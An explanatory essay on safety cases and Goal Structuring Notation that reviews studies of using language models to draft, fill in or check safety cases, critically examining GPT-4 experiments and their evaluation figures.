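# Human Expertise and the Automation of Safety Cases

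## What is a safety case, and what does the person who builds it do?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases for railway signals, nuclear plants, drug pumps, offshore platforms and, more recently, AI systems, usually because a regulator or a customer wants reasons to believe the system will not hurt anyone. A safety case is one type of assurance case; other types argue that a system is secure or reliable.

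Engineering projects produce many test reports, calculations and inspection records, and an outsider often cannot tell what they are meant to prove. The guidance in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British network of safety engineers, calls this "evidence without argument". In a safety case, the author writes down which claim each piece of evidence supports and how the smaller claims together support the main one.

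### A safety case for an X-ray machine

Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, give an example small enough to read in a minute. The machine is a backscatter X-ray scanner, similar to those at airports, and the danger is over-radiation, meaning a dose above the standard amount. In outline, the case runs:

- Goal G1: All causes of over-radiation have been eliminated
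  - Context C1: Identified all causes of over-radiation
  - Strategy S1: Argument over all identified causes
    - Goal G2: Software operating as intended
      - Solution Sn1: Formal verification results
      - Solution Sn2: Testing results
    - Goal G3: Timer interlock operating correctly
      - Solution Sn3: Fault tree analysis
      - Solution Sn4: Testing results

The labels come from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used diagram notation for safety cases, which has six kinds of element. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how a group of lower goals supports the goal above them; here, the strategy is to address each cause in turn. A context gives information the reader needs to interpret a claim, such as a description of the machine. A solution refers to a piece of evidence. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and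 a fault tree analysis starts from a failure and works back through the faults that could combine to produce it.

The X-ray diagram lacks the other two elements. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A justification gives the author's reason for a choice, for instance that an industry standard permits this form of argument.

C1 arguably has the wrong symbol in the diagram. Duan and colleagues draw it as a context, although their text calls it an assumption, and SCSC lists that substitution among the common errors in GSN. The difference matters because an assumption symbol marks a statement as unsupported, and here the whole case depends on that statement. If a third cause of over-radiation exists, G1 is false even if the software and the interlock both work perfectly. A well-drawn diagram can still contain this error, since GSN only records what the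 author asserts.

### The assessor's questions

The assessor, a person independent of whoever built the argument, examines and challenges the finished safety case. An assessor of the X-ray case would probably start with C1 and ask who looked for causes, and how. A fault in the power supply, or a technician who bypasses the interlock during maintenance, might fall outside both sub-claims. The assessor would also ask whether the tests cover real use, because the testers may have run an earlier version of the software or used settings that no airport uses. The proof and the tests may also share a weakness. If both start from the same written specification, and it permits too high a dose, the software will pass both.

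Each of these is a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of inference. SCSC distinguishes two ways a reviewer's knowledge can challenge an argument. In a rebuttal, the reviewer has evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as an incident report of an overdose. To undercut an argument, the reviewer accepts its premises but shows that the conclusion does not follow. In SCSC's example, a driver at 80 mph seems to be breaking the speed limit until someone points out that the road is private. In the X-ray case, even if the interlock ends every scan on time, a member of staff might scan the same person twice.

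In a method from Duan and colleagues, the reviewer lists the doubts about each piece of evidence and counts how many the team has resolved. Their illustrative figures are 5 of 6 for the formal verification, 6 of 7 for the software tests, 2 of 8 for the fault tree and 3 of 9 for the interlock tests, which add up to 16 of 30. They don't reduce the fractions, because 8 doubts resolved out of 10 reflects a more thorough search than 4 out of 5 and should give more confidence. All 30 doubts concern the four pieces of evidence and none concerns C1, so a team could resolve every one without asking whether a third cause exists. Counting known doubts can't replace the extensive domain knowledge that, according to SCSC, a reviewer needs to notice what an argument leaves out.

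### The modeller's work

The safety-case modeller is the engineer who builds the argument by choosing the claims, breaking them down and linking them to evidence. SCSC teaches a six-step method for this and illustrates it with an industrial press in a fictional factory. The safety researcher Tim Kelly developed the method in his doctoral thesis at the University of York.

The modeller has to learn the system well enough to state a top claim and its limits. For the press, the claim is that it is acceptably safe to operate within one named plant, and three contexts refer to its design, its operation and the plant. Beginners tend to start at too low a level, writing "interlocks fitted to machinery" where they should claim that the risk has fallen, so the reader never learns why interlocks were the right remedy.

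Next the modeller turns to the hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. In the example, the press has three operating hazards: the plunger can trap the operator's hands, the drive machinery can trap the hands, and the drive machinery can trap the upper body. The modeller makes each hazard a goal, so any hazard missing from the analysis will also be missing from the argument.

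Arguing hazard by hazard is a choice. The press argument has a second strand, in which the modeller claims compliance with each applicable standard and regulation. SCSC advises the modeller to picture the reader and ask which statements would convince that person. Often the modeller can start from an argument pattern, a reusable template for part of a safety case with blanks to fill in. SCSC's sample pattern has blanks for a piece of software, the system around it, each hazard, and each way the software could contribute to that hazard. The partly completed table for aircraft brake-control software names three hazards: runway excursion, runway overrun, and fire from overheated brakes. The entry for the software's contribution to each is "TBD". The modeller can see from the pattern that the question needs an answer, but someone who understands brake software still has to find it.

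The modeller then looks for evidence to support the claims. Sometimes this is simple, as when an inspection report supports a claim about the design of the press's safety cage. More often, SCSC warns, the modeller reaches the lowest claim and finds that the available evidence does not quite cover it. If a search turns up nothing better, the modeller has to weaken the claim and revise every claim above it that depends on it. For example, if the interlock tests on the X-ray machine used only new machines, the modeller would have to limit G3 to new machines and then revise G1. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) also tells authors to change the argument or the claims in response to contrary evidence, and never to leave that evidence out.

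Ideally, reviewers start challenging the argument long before it is finished. In SCSC's review process, they first make sure they understand the argument, then look for structural faults such as circular reasoning, then ask whether the author has explained enough, and only then try to defeat the argument. Reviewers also audit the evidence. If the modeller claims that the team has closed every hazard in the log, a reviewer checks the log. SCSC suggests that software could handle some of the structural checks, and adds that the later steps take more intellectual effort and domain knowledge. The modeller answers each challenge with better evidence, a clearer explanation or a narrower claim.

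The work continues after approval. SCSC expects the case to change whenever the design, the use or the available knowledge changes, and expects managers to consult it when deciding whether to deploy, modify or retire the system. A software update to the X-ray scanner would put Sn1 and Sn2 in doubt, because both describe the old version. The modeller would have to work out which claims still hold.

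### Who owns the case and who accepts it

The modeller usually works for an organisation that is responsible for the result. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, calls an organisation responsible for a safety case a "dutyholder". This is typically the operator of the site. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the dutyholder writes and owns the case. Under ONR's inspection guidance, the dutyholder is also responsible for safety, and inspectors judge whether its arrangements are adequate.

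Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe a similar split in certification, where the developer prepares the case and reviews it internally, and the certification authority decides whether to accept it. An assessor may be on either side but must be independent of the modeller. Reviewers generally know the system less well than the case's authors do, and SCSC reports that they often have to perform "industrial archaeology" to extract the argument from the documents.

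The size of real cases makes this worse. The X-ray example has nine boxes, but a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages, with nearly 400 supporting documents, according to a survey that Yu and colleagues cite. Large cases can take months to write. Regulators have noticed the length. In 2026 ONR replaced two of its guides on safety cases with one, as part of an effort to make cases practical again for the people who run the plants.

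Outside the nuclear industry, requirements vary a good deal. The examples below come from SCSC's list of standards and regulations.

| Sector | Standard or rule | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | Developers argue for functional safety, compiling evidence as the project goes on |
| Self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products | UL 4600 | Developers must address a prescribed set of topics in the case |
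| Rail signalling | EN 50129 | Suppliers write a six-part case covering quality management, safety management and technical safety |
| Infusion pumps in the United States | Food and Drug Administration guidance | Manufacturers prepare an assurance case report before marketing the pump |
| Gas supply in Great Britain | Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996 | The Health and Safety Executive must accept the case before a company conveys gas |
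| Offshore petroleum in Australia | Offshore safety regulations of 2009 | Operators need a case in force to build, run, modify or decommission a facility |

AI developers are now adopting safety cases. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the method suits AI less well than it suits railways. Developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, so the list of hazards can quickly go out of date. The tested version can too, because an outside supplier may update the model without telling the company that wrote the case.

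### Four tasks that a machine might take over

Most current proposals for automating this work rely on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and carry out multi-step tasks. An LLM can produce fluent but false statements, and it may answer the same question differently at different times. Many developers therefore add retrieval, in which a program searches the project's own documents and gives the model the relevant passages, so that it need not rely on what it learned in training. A model that receives only the name of the X-ray scanner can write only about such scanners in general, but retrieval lets it use this scanner's hazard analysis if the search finds the right page and the page is correct. Some systems also act as agents, which NASA describes in its software engineering handbook as AI that plans,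 uses tools and takes actions within defined authority.

"Automating safety cases" can mean several things. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman (2025) separate producing an argument from assessing one. It helps to divide the work further, into drafting, finding objections, reviewing and accepting, because a mistake has different consequences in each task.

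When the model drafts a safety case, it writes the goals and strategies and links them to evidence. Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues tried this with the X-ray case in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023). A draft that omits a cause of over-radiation is dangerous only if everyone who handles it later also misses the omission.

A model used to find objections takes an existing argument and proposes defeaters. An engineer can review twenty poor suggestions in an afternoon, and a good one might reveal the third cause. If the model misses an objection, the team is no worse off than before, unless its members stopped looking for objections themselves because they had used the model.

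The reviewer has to decide whether the argument, with its evidence and the answers to objections, is strong enough, and mistakenly approving it lets a flawed case through. Yu and colleagues wrote their prompts to help human reviewers with this task.

Accepting a safety case means deciding, based on it, that the system may go into use. Under the British gas regulations, a public authority makes that decision, which has legal force. Even a very accurate reviewing tool would not settle who should make the decision.

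Full automation, in the strict sense, means producing and accepting a safety case with no person checking its content. Much milder arrangements are also called automation. One company might have a model draft every line and have engineers check all of it. Another might write its cases by hand and let a model approve them. The first company has automated more of the labour but kept its engineers' ability to stop an unsafe system, which the second has given up.

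## Where does the claim that modellers must stay involved come from?

Sivakumar and colleagues, a team at York University in Toronto, seem to have been the first to test whether an LLM could replace the safety-case modeller. They wanted to remove human effort from the job. Older programs could already assemble safety cases from design models or formal proofs, but one of the team's complaints about one such tool was that people still had to turn certification criteria into goals by hand. In December 2023 the team had GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, write safety cases, and concluded that modellers must stay involved, "at least for now".

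### A quiz and two small safety cases

The team borrowed their method from Chen and colleagues, who had tested GPT-4 on goal models earlier that year. Goal models are diagrams of a system's aims and how those aims depend on one another.

The team began by giving GPT-4 a quiz of 19 questions about GSN. Thirteen concerned its rules, such as which elements may connect to which, and six asked for small samples, such as a goal with two sub-goals. Two graduate students graded the answers from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate) over four rounds. The average was 1.44, which the team equates with a university grade of A. The graders agreed fairly well, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.73. This measure compares how often two graders rank a pair of answers in the same order with how often they rank it in opposite orders, and 1 means they always agree. GPT-4 got one basic point wrong. It answered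 that assumptions and justifications appear as text in brackets, but GSN draws both as ellipses. The team avoided the problem from then on by asking for text outlines instead of diagrams.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 had to recreate two published safety cases written by people, and the team scored its versions against these reference cases. One was the X-ray case, which has nine elements. The other has 14 elements and covers a machine-learning component that uses microphones at a car's wheels to classify the road surface from tyre noise. The car adjusts its chassis and powertrain controls based on this classification, so reporting a dry road when the road is wet is dangerous.

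Every prompt contained a definition of a safety case, the name of the system and the aim of the argument. The team varied whether the prompt also included domain knowledge about the system and whether it included GSN's rules with an example, which gave four conditions. They ran each condition four times to allow for variation in GPT-4's answers, producing 16 safety cases per system and 32 in all.

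Two graduate students and a faculty member rated the results for similarity and reasonableness, each on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Similarity is how closely the generated case matches the reference. Reasonableness is whether the elements GPT-4 added could plausibly have been in the reference.

The third measure, cosine similarity, needs no human rater. Here, an older language model called BERT turned each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. Texts on the same subject tend to get similar lists, whether or not their reasoning is good.

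| Added to the prompt | Tyre noise: similarity | Tyre noise: reasonableness | Tyre noise: cosine | X-ray: similarity | X-ray: reasonableness | X-ray: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 2.75 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| Domain knowledge | 2.8 | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Notation rules | 3.25 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.82 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.90 |
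| Average | 3.0 | 2.69 | 0.89 | 3.38 | 2.31 | 0.87 |

The raters found the drafts moderately close to the references. They judged the X-ray drafts to be further from their reference than the tyre-noise drafts were from theirs, but more reasonable, so which system GPT-4 handled better depends on the measure. One explanation is that GPT-4 wrote more than the references contain, since a sensible extra branch makes a draft less similar to its reference without making it worse. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) count an average of about 16 elements in the 32 generated cases and 11.5 in the two references.

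Sivakumar and colleagues describe one such branch. In an X-ray run without domain knowledge, GPT-4 added a goal about compliance with safety standards, supported by certification documents, training records and operation manuals. They count these as valid elements, and the goal is a good one (SCSC's press argument has a strand just like it). But the prompt didn't mention any certificates or training records. GPT-4 supplied evidence that would be useful if it existed, and rating that evidence as reasonable doesn't establish that a project has it. In a real safety case, an assessor who asked for the certificate and found none would presumably reject the claim.

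### Why the team kept the modeller

Sivakumar and colleagues gave three reasons for keeping modellers in the process. Modellers have domain knowledge and years of experience. They also think critically, which matters when building an argument. Third, safety-critical systems need more precision than GPT-4 could provide, since its safety cases were at best "approximately 80-90 percent structurally and semantically correct".

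They proposed two ways for a person to take part. In step-by-step guidance, an engineer refines the draft with GPT-4 over several exchanges until it fits the particular system. In expert analysis afterwards, a safety expert reviews the finished draft, checks that nothing relevant is missing and makes changes. The two could produce quite different results in the X-ray case, because an engineer guiding the draft can ask about the causes of over-radiation before GPT-4 has written any sub-goals, while an expert who receives the finished draft has to notice that a cause is missing from an argument that already looks complete.

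The team tried neither arrangement. No modeller corrected a GPT-4 draft during the experiment, so the results can't show whether human involvement would have closed the gap, or how long that would have taken.

### The 80–90 percent figure

Sivakumar and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 80–90 percent. The most likely source is the cosine scores, which average 0.89 and 0.87. If so, the figure can't support a statement about structure, because, as the team point out, cosine similarity doesn't directly assess structural correctness. The figure could also come from the quiz, where an average of 1.44 on a scale from 1 to 5 converts to 89 percent, but the quiz was about notation. The raters' similarity scores are the only human judgement of how well the drafts matched the references, and the same crude conversion turns them into 50 percent for tyre noise and about 40 percent for the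 X-ray machine.

The cosine scores may also reveal little about content. In the tyre-noise case, the raters put the drafts written with no extra information furthest from the reference, at 3.5, and the drafts written with both kinds of information closest, at 2.5. This was the largest difference the raters saw, but the cosine scores for the two groups were almost the same, at 0.900 and 0.895. The team did not report a score for two unrelated safety cases, such as the X-ray and tyre-noise references, so there is no baseline for judging whether 0.87 is high.

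The scoring program may have inflated the scores. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024), a master's thesis that extends the experiment, includes the script. The script cuts or pads every text to 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), then averages over all 512 positions, including the padding. The X-ray reference is nine short lines, so most of its positions are padding, which probably makes any two short texts look alike.

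Measures of shared wording give much lower results. In the thesis, Sivakumar replaced the raters' similarity scores with two such measures, both running from 0 to 1, and added a third reference case, for a car's lane-keeping system. The averages were 0.049 for matching sequences of characters and 0.017 for BLEU, which counts shared runs of words. Sivakumar attributes the low values to differences in vocabulary and to no two safety cases being identical. That is reasonable, since two engineers describing the same interlock would also choose different words. But if several different safety cases can be equally good, closeness to one of them doesn't measure correctness, yet Sivakumar kept the 80–90 percent figure unchanged.

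In 2026 Ikhwantri and Marijan rescored the same 32 cases, this time element by element. They paired the elements of each reference with elements of the generated case, then checked whether the links between paired elements agreed. They report that 99 percent of the reference elements could be paired, but only about 20 percent of GPT-4's links matched a link in the reference. They conclude that LLMs capture content more reliably than structure.

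That would count against "structurally correct", but Ikhwantri and Marijan's numbers also have problems. They define the pairing without a minimum similarity, so nearly every reference element will be paired with something if the generated case is at least as long as the reference. The average text similarity in their data is only 0.042. The dataset they started from contained only the text of the elements, so they used a later model, GPT-4o, to work out the links, and some of the wrong links may be GPT-4o's mistakes.

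So the 80–90 percent figure is best treated as an impression. Even a sound percentage would not show where the errors are, which is what an assessor most wants to know. In a nine-element case, 89 percent correct means one wrong element, which could be anything from a wrong symbol to a missing cause of over-radiation.

### Which reasons the experiment tested

Of the three reasons, the team varied only domain knowledge in the experiment, and the results are mixed. Adding it improved the similarity scores for tyre noise by 0.7 without the notation rules and by 0.75 with them. For the X-ray machine, it improved the scores by 0.5 without the rules and not at all with them. Each score is an average over four runs, so an improvement of 0.5 is two rating points in total, which could easily be chance.

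The X-ray prompt in Sivakumar's thesis shows what "domain knowledge" meant in practice. It lists the reference case's four solutions, grouped under the software and the timer interlock, which largely reveals the two sub-goals. The 2023 paper presumably used the same prompt, since its cosine and reasonableness scores for the X-ray machine match those in the thesis. Even with this help, the drafts scored only 3.0 and 3.5. Extra information helped more in the tyre-noise case, perhaps because its reference relies on more unusual evidence, such as a maximum distance threshold, that GPT-4 could hardly have guessed.

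The experiment supports the claim that GPT-4 often wrote a closer match when someone gave it facts about the system. It doesn't show that a modeller has to supply those facts. The team took them from published papers, and a retrieval program might have found the same ones in a project's files. The experience that lets an engineer suspect a third cause of over-radiation differs from a list of available test reports, and nobody in the experiment had to use that experience.

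The team did not test their claim about critical thinking. They asked GPT-4 to produce an argument, but never to find fault with one or to question whether the list of causes was complete. They also had no modeller do the same task, so they could not measure what a person's critical thinking would have added.

Sivakumar and colleagues tested the point about precision only in part. The raters found a gap between the drafts and the references, but the researchers don't cite a standard for how close is close enough, and they don't know how an engineer would have scored with the same prompt. An engineer who was given five short answers about an X-ray scanner, and had never seen the reference, would probably also have written a draft that differed considerably from it.

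The team acknowledge several of these limits. They describe their safety cases as modest in size, say the published papers may omit important details about the two systems, and call for more experiments. None of the raters was a practising assessor. Graydon and Lehman raise broader objections to quizzes and to tests in which a model must replicate a human-made case.

The recommendation may still have been right. In 2023 there was no evidence that GPT-4 could write a safety case unaided, and a company that wants to remove a safety check ought to show that the check isn't needed. But the recommendation rests mostly on that ordinary caution and only a little on the experiment.

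### Later papers

The first paper and the thesis came from the same project as two later publications. One is a workshop paper, Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models*. The other is a journal version, *Prompting GPT-4 to support automatic safety case generation*, in *Expert Systems with Applications*. Later researchers cite more than one version. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), for example, cites both the first paper and the journal article. Anyone counting citations could easily mistake one line of work for several independent findings.

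In the thesis, Sivakumar repeated the three reasons almost word for word, but added that more advanced models "may undermine our conclusions". People tend to remember a shorter, less careful version, that experts must stay in the loop.

The Toronto group kept the same view as it moved on to other tasks. *SmartGSN* (2024) describes an online tool for managing assurance cases semi-automatically, with a person still in charge. Odu, Belle and Wang turned to a self-driving system in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*. In 2025, Yu and colleagues, including Sivakumar and Belle, tested how well four newer models could review existing assurance cases: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They found that LLMs "cannot yet replace human reviewers", because the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to be useful. That conclusion resembles the one from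 2023, but it provides little evidence about whether the models could write an assurance case.

Work outside the group on a related task also supports the claim. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) automated as much as they could of the hazard analysis and risk assessment that precedes safety requirements for self-driving vehicles. They concluded that expert review "remains crucial" for making sure the results are valid. Unlike in the Toronto experiment, working safety experts reviewed the output as part of an industrial workflow. However, the study covers the list of hazards, not the argument that a modeller builds on it.

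The closest thing to a new test of drafting is *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, August 2026). In this study, a newer open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote 70 assurance cases for a wildfire-monitoring system, to show compliance with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. The model searched the manufacturer's documents as it worked. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in the drafts, 307 (86.2 percent) came with a reference to a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues state that this percentage measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct or the assurance case valid. It is unrelated to the earlier figure of 80 to 90 percent. They did not score the drafts against cases written by people.

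Nobody appears to have repeated the December 2023 experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026, although such models are far more capable than GPT-4. Sivakumar and colleagues' prompts are online, and the two reference cases have 23 elements in total, so a repeat would take little work apart from the rating, which they found laborious. But it would need new reference cases, because both of the old ones have been on the web for years, written out line by line in the 2023 paper, and a recent model may well have been trained on them.

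## How is a safety case generated automatically, and what must people supply?

In the 2023 experiment in Toronto, GPT-4 wrote each safety case from a single prompt. Most other methods start from material engineers have already produced, such as a design model, a proof, an argument pattern or a set of project documents. How much work these methods save depends partly on whether the project would have needed that material anyway.

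### Assembly from design models and proofs

The oldest generators use information that engineering teams already keep in machine-readable form, such as a model of a system's components or the output of a verification program, and don't use a language model. In the early 2010s, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center tried this on an experimental unmanned aircraft. Their method turned the results of a formal verification of the flight software into pieces of argument, then joined them to pieces that engineers had written from the aircraft's safety analysis.

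For the X-ray scanner, a program of this type could write most of what belongs under G2, "Software operating as intended", because a proof records its assumptions and conclusions. It couldn't write C1, because a proof about the software doesn't list the other possible causes of an overdose. An engineer would still have to supply that list.

*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) describes several other programs that fill in whole argument patterns. In a method called weaving, the program copies information from a model of the system's design into the pattern's blanks. For the brake-control pattern in SCSC's guidance, an engineer might specify that the blank for hazards takes every entry in the project's hazard table, and the program would then make one goal per entry. Weaving only suits companies that design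 their systems with such models. Other researchers use a reference table that records which document belongs in which blank, but Odu and colleagues warn that a badly maintained reference table can leave out important evidence.

Before a program can fill in a pattern, someone has to define exactly what a pattern is. Denney and Pai did so in 2013 with a directed hypergraph, a network in which one link can join an element to several others at once, as S1 joins G1 to both G2 and G3. Someone also has to choose the pattern. Odu and colleagues mention in their Baidu Apollo paper a 2022 program by Ramakrishna and colleagues that automates part of this choice. It treats the choice as a coverage problem, searching for a set of patterns that together cover what the case has to argue. The program can only pick from patterns that people have already written, so the finished case will have no place for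 maintenance staff if none of those patterns has one.

### Filling in a pattern with an LLM

In their 2024 study, Odu and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to do the copying. They first rewrote each pattern as predicates, which are short formal statements. In the X-ray case, one predicate might be that G1 is a goal, and another that S1 supports G1. The predicates also have to capture the special symbols that GSN uses in patterns to mark parts that are repeated for each item, parts that are optional, and choices between alternatives.

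The model receives the predicates and facts about the system, and returns a safety case as indented text. It determines which fact goes in each blank, so nobody has to build a design model or a reference table. People still choose the pattern, translate it into predicates and collect the facts. The Toronto group has built this method into SmartGSN.

A pattern fixes most of the connections between elements in advance, which should reduce the mismatched links that Ikhwantri and Marijan found in drafts that GPT-4 wrote without one. But Odu and colleagues reported that the models had trouble with some pattern-specific relationships. They judged the results worse than an expert's and recommended a semi-automatic approach.

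### The Baidu Apollo experiment

Odu, Belle and Wang then applied the method to Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system with more than 6,000 files and 28 machine-learning models. They wrote a safety case by hand for the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go, and had GPT-4o recreate the case.

The manual work began with a hazard analysis. The team listed five functions of the component, put "wrongly" in front of each to get five malfunctions, and defined seven driving situations. From these they derived four safety goals, such as preventing collisions at intersections. They turned the goals into requirements, described the system and its surroundings, and filled in three patterns from AMLAS, a published method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. This produced sixteen artefacts (documents and other project material). Two authors then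 reviewed the case against nine criteria and refined it. The final version has 38 elements, including 15 goals, 6 strategies and 5 solutions.

GPT-4o made five attempts with each of two prompts. The fuller prompt contained the pattern, its predicates, an explanation of GSN, a worked example about a different system, and information about Apollo. The other was a short request for a safety case for Apollo's trajectory prediction component, laid out as a tree. The averages were:

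| Prompt | Exact match | BLEU | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and expert inputs | 0.386 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Short request | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.212 |

On all three measures, 1 is the best possible score. Exact match measures word-for-word agreement with the reference case, while BLEU also gives some credit for partial matches. Semantic similarity is the cosine measure from the 2023 experiment. None of them tests whether a statement is true. "Timer interlock operating correctly" and "timer interlock operating incorrectly" share three of their four words and two of their three word pairs, but only the first describes a scanner that is safe to stand in.

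The fuller prompt did far better, and Odu and colleagues take this as support for combining human expertise with an LLM. However, the information about Apollo in that prompt included artefacts from the manual case. People had already found the hazards, written the requirements and described the system, so GPT-4o only had to arrange their work in a template they had chosen. That may still be useful to a company, but it is a much smaller job than producing a safety case.

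The fuller prompt also had an advantage that has little to do with expertise. Only that prompt included the pattern, which supplies some of the reference case's wording, so GPT-4o could score higher by copying the pattern's fixed text. The two prompts differ in five ways, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences. A third condition, with the pattern but no facts about Apollo, would have shown how much of the 0.82 came from the pattern.

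Odu and colleagues also wanted to know whether an LLM could outperform human experts. Their scoring couldn't have shown this, because a draft that corrected a mistake in the reference would have lost points for differing from it.

### Building the argument by logic

Some researchers treat a safety case more like a proof, and have a program check whether each claim follows from the ones below it. In *Trusta*, Chen, Deng and Du (2023) describe a desktop program that combines this check with an LLM. The user enters a goal, the LLM suggests sub-goals, and the user accepts or changes them. The LLM then translates each goal into a formula, which the user can also correct. Finally, a constraint solver, which tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks the tree of goals from the bottom up. If the sub-goals don't guarantee the goal above them, the solver returns a counterexample.

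Suppose the X-ray dose must stay below 10 units per scan. The sub-goals are that the tube emits at most 3 units a second and that the interlock ends every scan within 3 seconds. From these, the solver can confirm that the dose never exceeds 9 units. If an engineer later changes the interlock limit to 4 seconds, the solver will report that the dose could reach 12. Software does this check more reliably than a reviewer who is tired from reading hundreds of pages. But if a power fault can double the tube's output, the first sub-goal is false, and the solver cannot detect that from the formulas.

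Chen and colleagues report that, in industrial case studies, Trusta quickly found subtle problems that people usually miss. They also had three language models of the time draft assurance cases, and found the drafts 50 to 80 percent similar to cases written by people.

Assurance 2.0, a framework by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, limits the modeller to a few kinds of reasoning step and requires a stated justification for each. The Clarissa research project built tools for the framework. A central idea is the "theory", a reusable piece of argument that states the conditions under which a conclusion holds. A program can build an argument from theories by working backwards from the goal. It looks for a theory whose conclusion matches the goal, turns that theory's conditions into new goals, and repeats until it reaches claims that need evidence.

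For the X-ray scanner, a theory might include the rule that a hazard is under control if the list of its causes is complete and the manufacturer has dealt with every listed cause. A program that applied this theory to G1 would produce a separate goal that the list is complete. In the original diagram, that claim is in a context box, where a reader can easily miss it. The method can therefore expose the weakest point of the argument, but only if whoever wrote the theory thought of the condition. It can't determine who should look for further causes or whether they looked hard enough.

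Odu and colleagues report that Murugesan and colleagues, who worked on Clarissa, translated assurance cases into the logic programming language Prolog to check them for consistency and completeness. Completeness here refers only to the argument and evidence as written, so a case can pass the check and still omit a hazard. There is also less evidence for the benefits of formal logic than its supporters suggest. In 2015 Graydon, the NASA engineer, surveyed twenty studies that proposed formal assurance arguments and found that most speculated about the advantages without offering proof.

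### Agents that search a company's documents

With all of these methods, people must collect the facts. In the wildfire-monitor study, Ikhwantri and colleagues had an agent do part of this work. The monitor is made by a small company and has environmental sensors and a camera. Each assurance case had to show that the monitor met one requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products.

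Before the agent starts, a program cuts the company's design documents, test reports and audit records into overlapping passages of 3,000 characters, so that fewer sentences lose their context. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, much as BERT did for the cosine scores. The agent then receives one legal requirement and a product description of fewer than 1,800 characters. It writes a search query, gets back the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, reads them, and writes a better query. It can also list the file names first and restrict a search to certain files. Once it judges that it has enough material, it writes the argument as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. Its instructions require it to state any gaps and to save nothing until the user confirms.

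People had to supply the documents, the product description, the choice of requirements and the instructions. This was much less than the Baidu Apollo study required, and most of it already existed.

The 70 cases address only seven requirements, apparently with ten cases for each. The 307 evidence items that had a source referred to only 42 different source entries, and just 22 of those had a file extension. Ikhwantri and colleagues attribute this to the untidy records of a small company, which is plausible, but an assessor would still need to know which document each of the other 20 entries refers to.

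The remaining 49 items had no source, and the team suggest using such items to find gaps in a company's documentation before an audit. That could work well, but a source may be missing either because the company never wrote the document or because the agent failed to find it. Someone who knows the company's files can usually tell which.

Ikhwantri and colleagues warn that the share of linked items measures only traceability, so a linked test report may still describe old software or fail to support the claim. They add that a company that needs a higher level of security has to change its practices, because further editing of the assurance case won't provide it. The study was meant to help small companies without compliance specialists, where the person who checks the agent's work may not be an expert.

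An LLM can also receive the system's documents directly, without a search. Zambou Zambou (2025) did this for U-SHIFT, an autonomous vehicle, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, a master's thesis from the German Aerospace Center. Zambou Zambou gave a small model, Llama-3-8B, extra training on example safety cases, then provided it with a safety analysis and a description of the system. A larger LLM wrote the training examples, including both the sample safety analyses and the safety cases based on them.

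The model couldn't handle the whole vehicle, so Zambou Zambou divided it by hand into subsystems and generated separate cases for three of them: onboarding, control and communication. The results matched the supplied analyses well. But dividing a vehicle this way is itself a safety decision. If the vehicle moves off while a passenger is boarding, the fault lies in the interaction between the onboarding and control systems, and each system's case could look sound without covering it.

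### What domain knowledge consists of

Sivakumar and colleagues cited the modeller's domain knowledge as a reason to keep the modeller. Domain knowledge includes several things, some of which are harder to give to a machine than others.

**Documented facts** about the particular system, such as its requirements, test results and software version, are the easiest to supply. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) point out that such facts about medical devices are often private and therefore missing from a model's training data. Retrieval can supply them, but few researchers rely on it. Of the 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering that they reviewed, 14 dealt with assurance cases. Nine of those relied mainly on prompting, and only two on retrieval.

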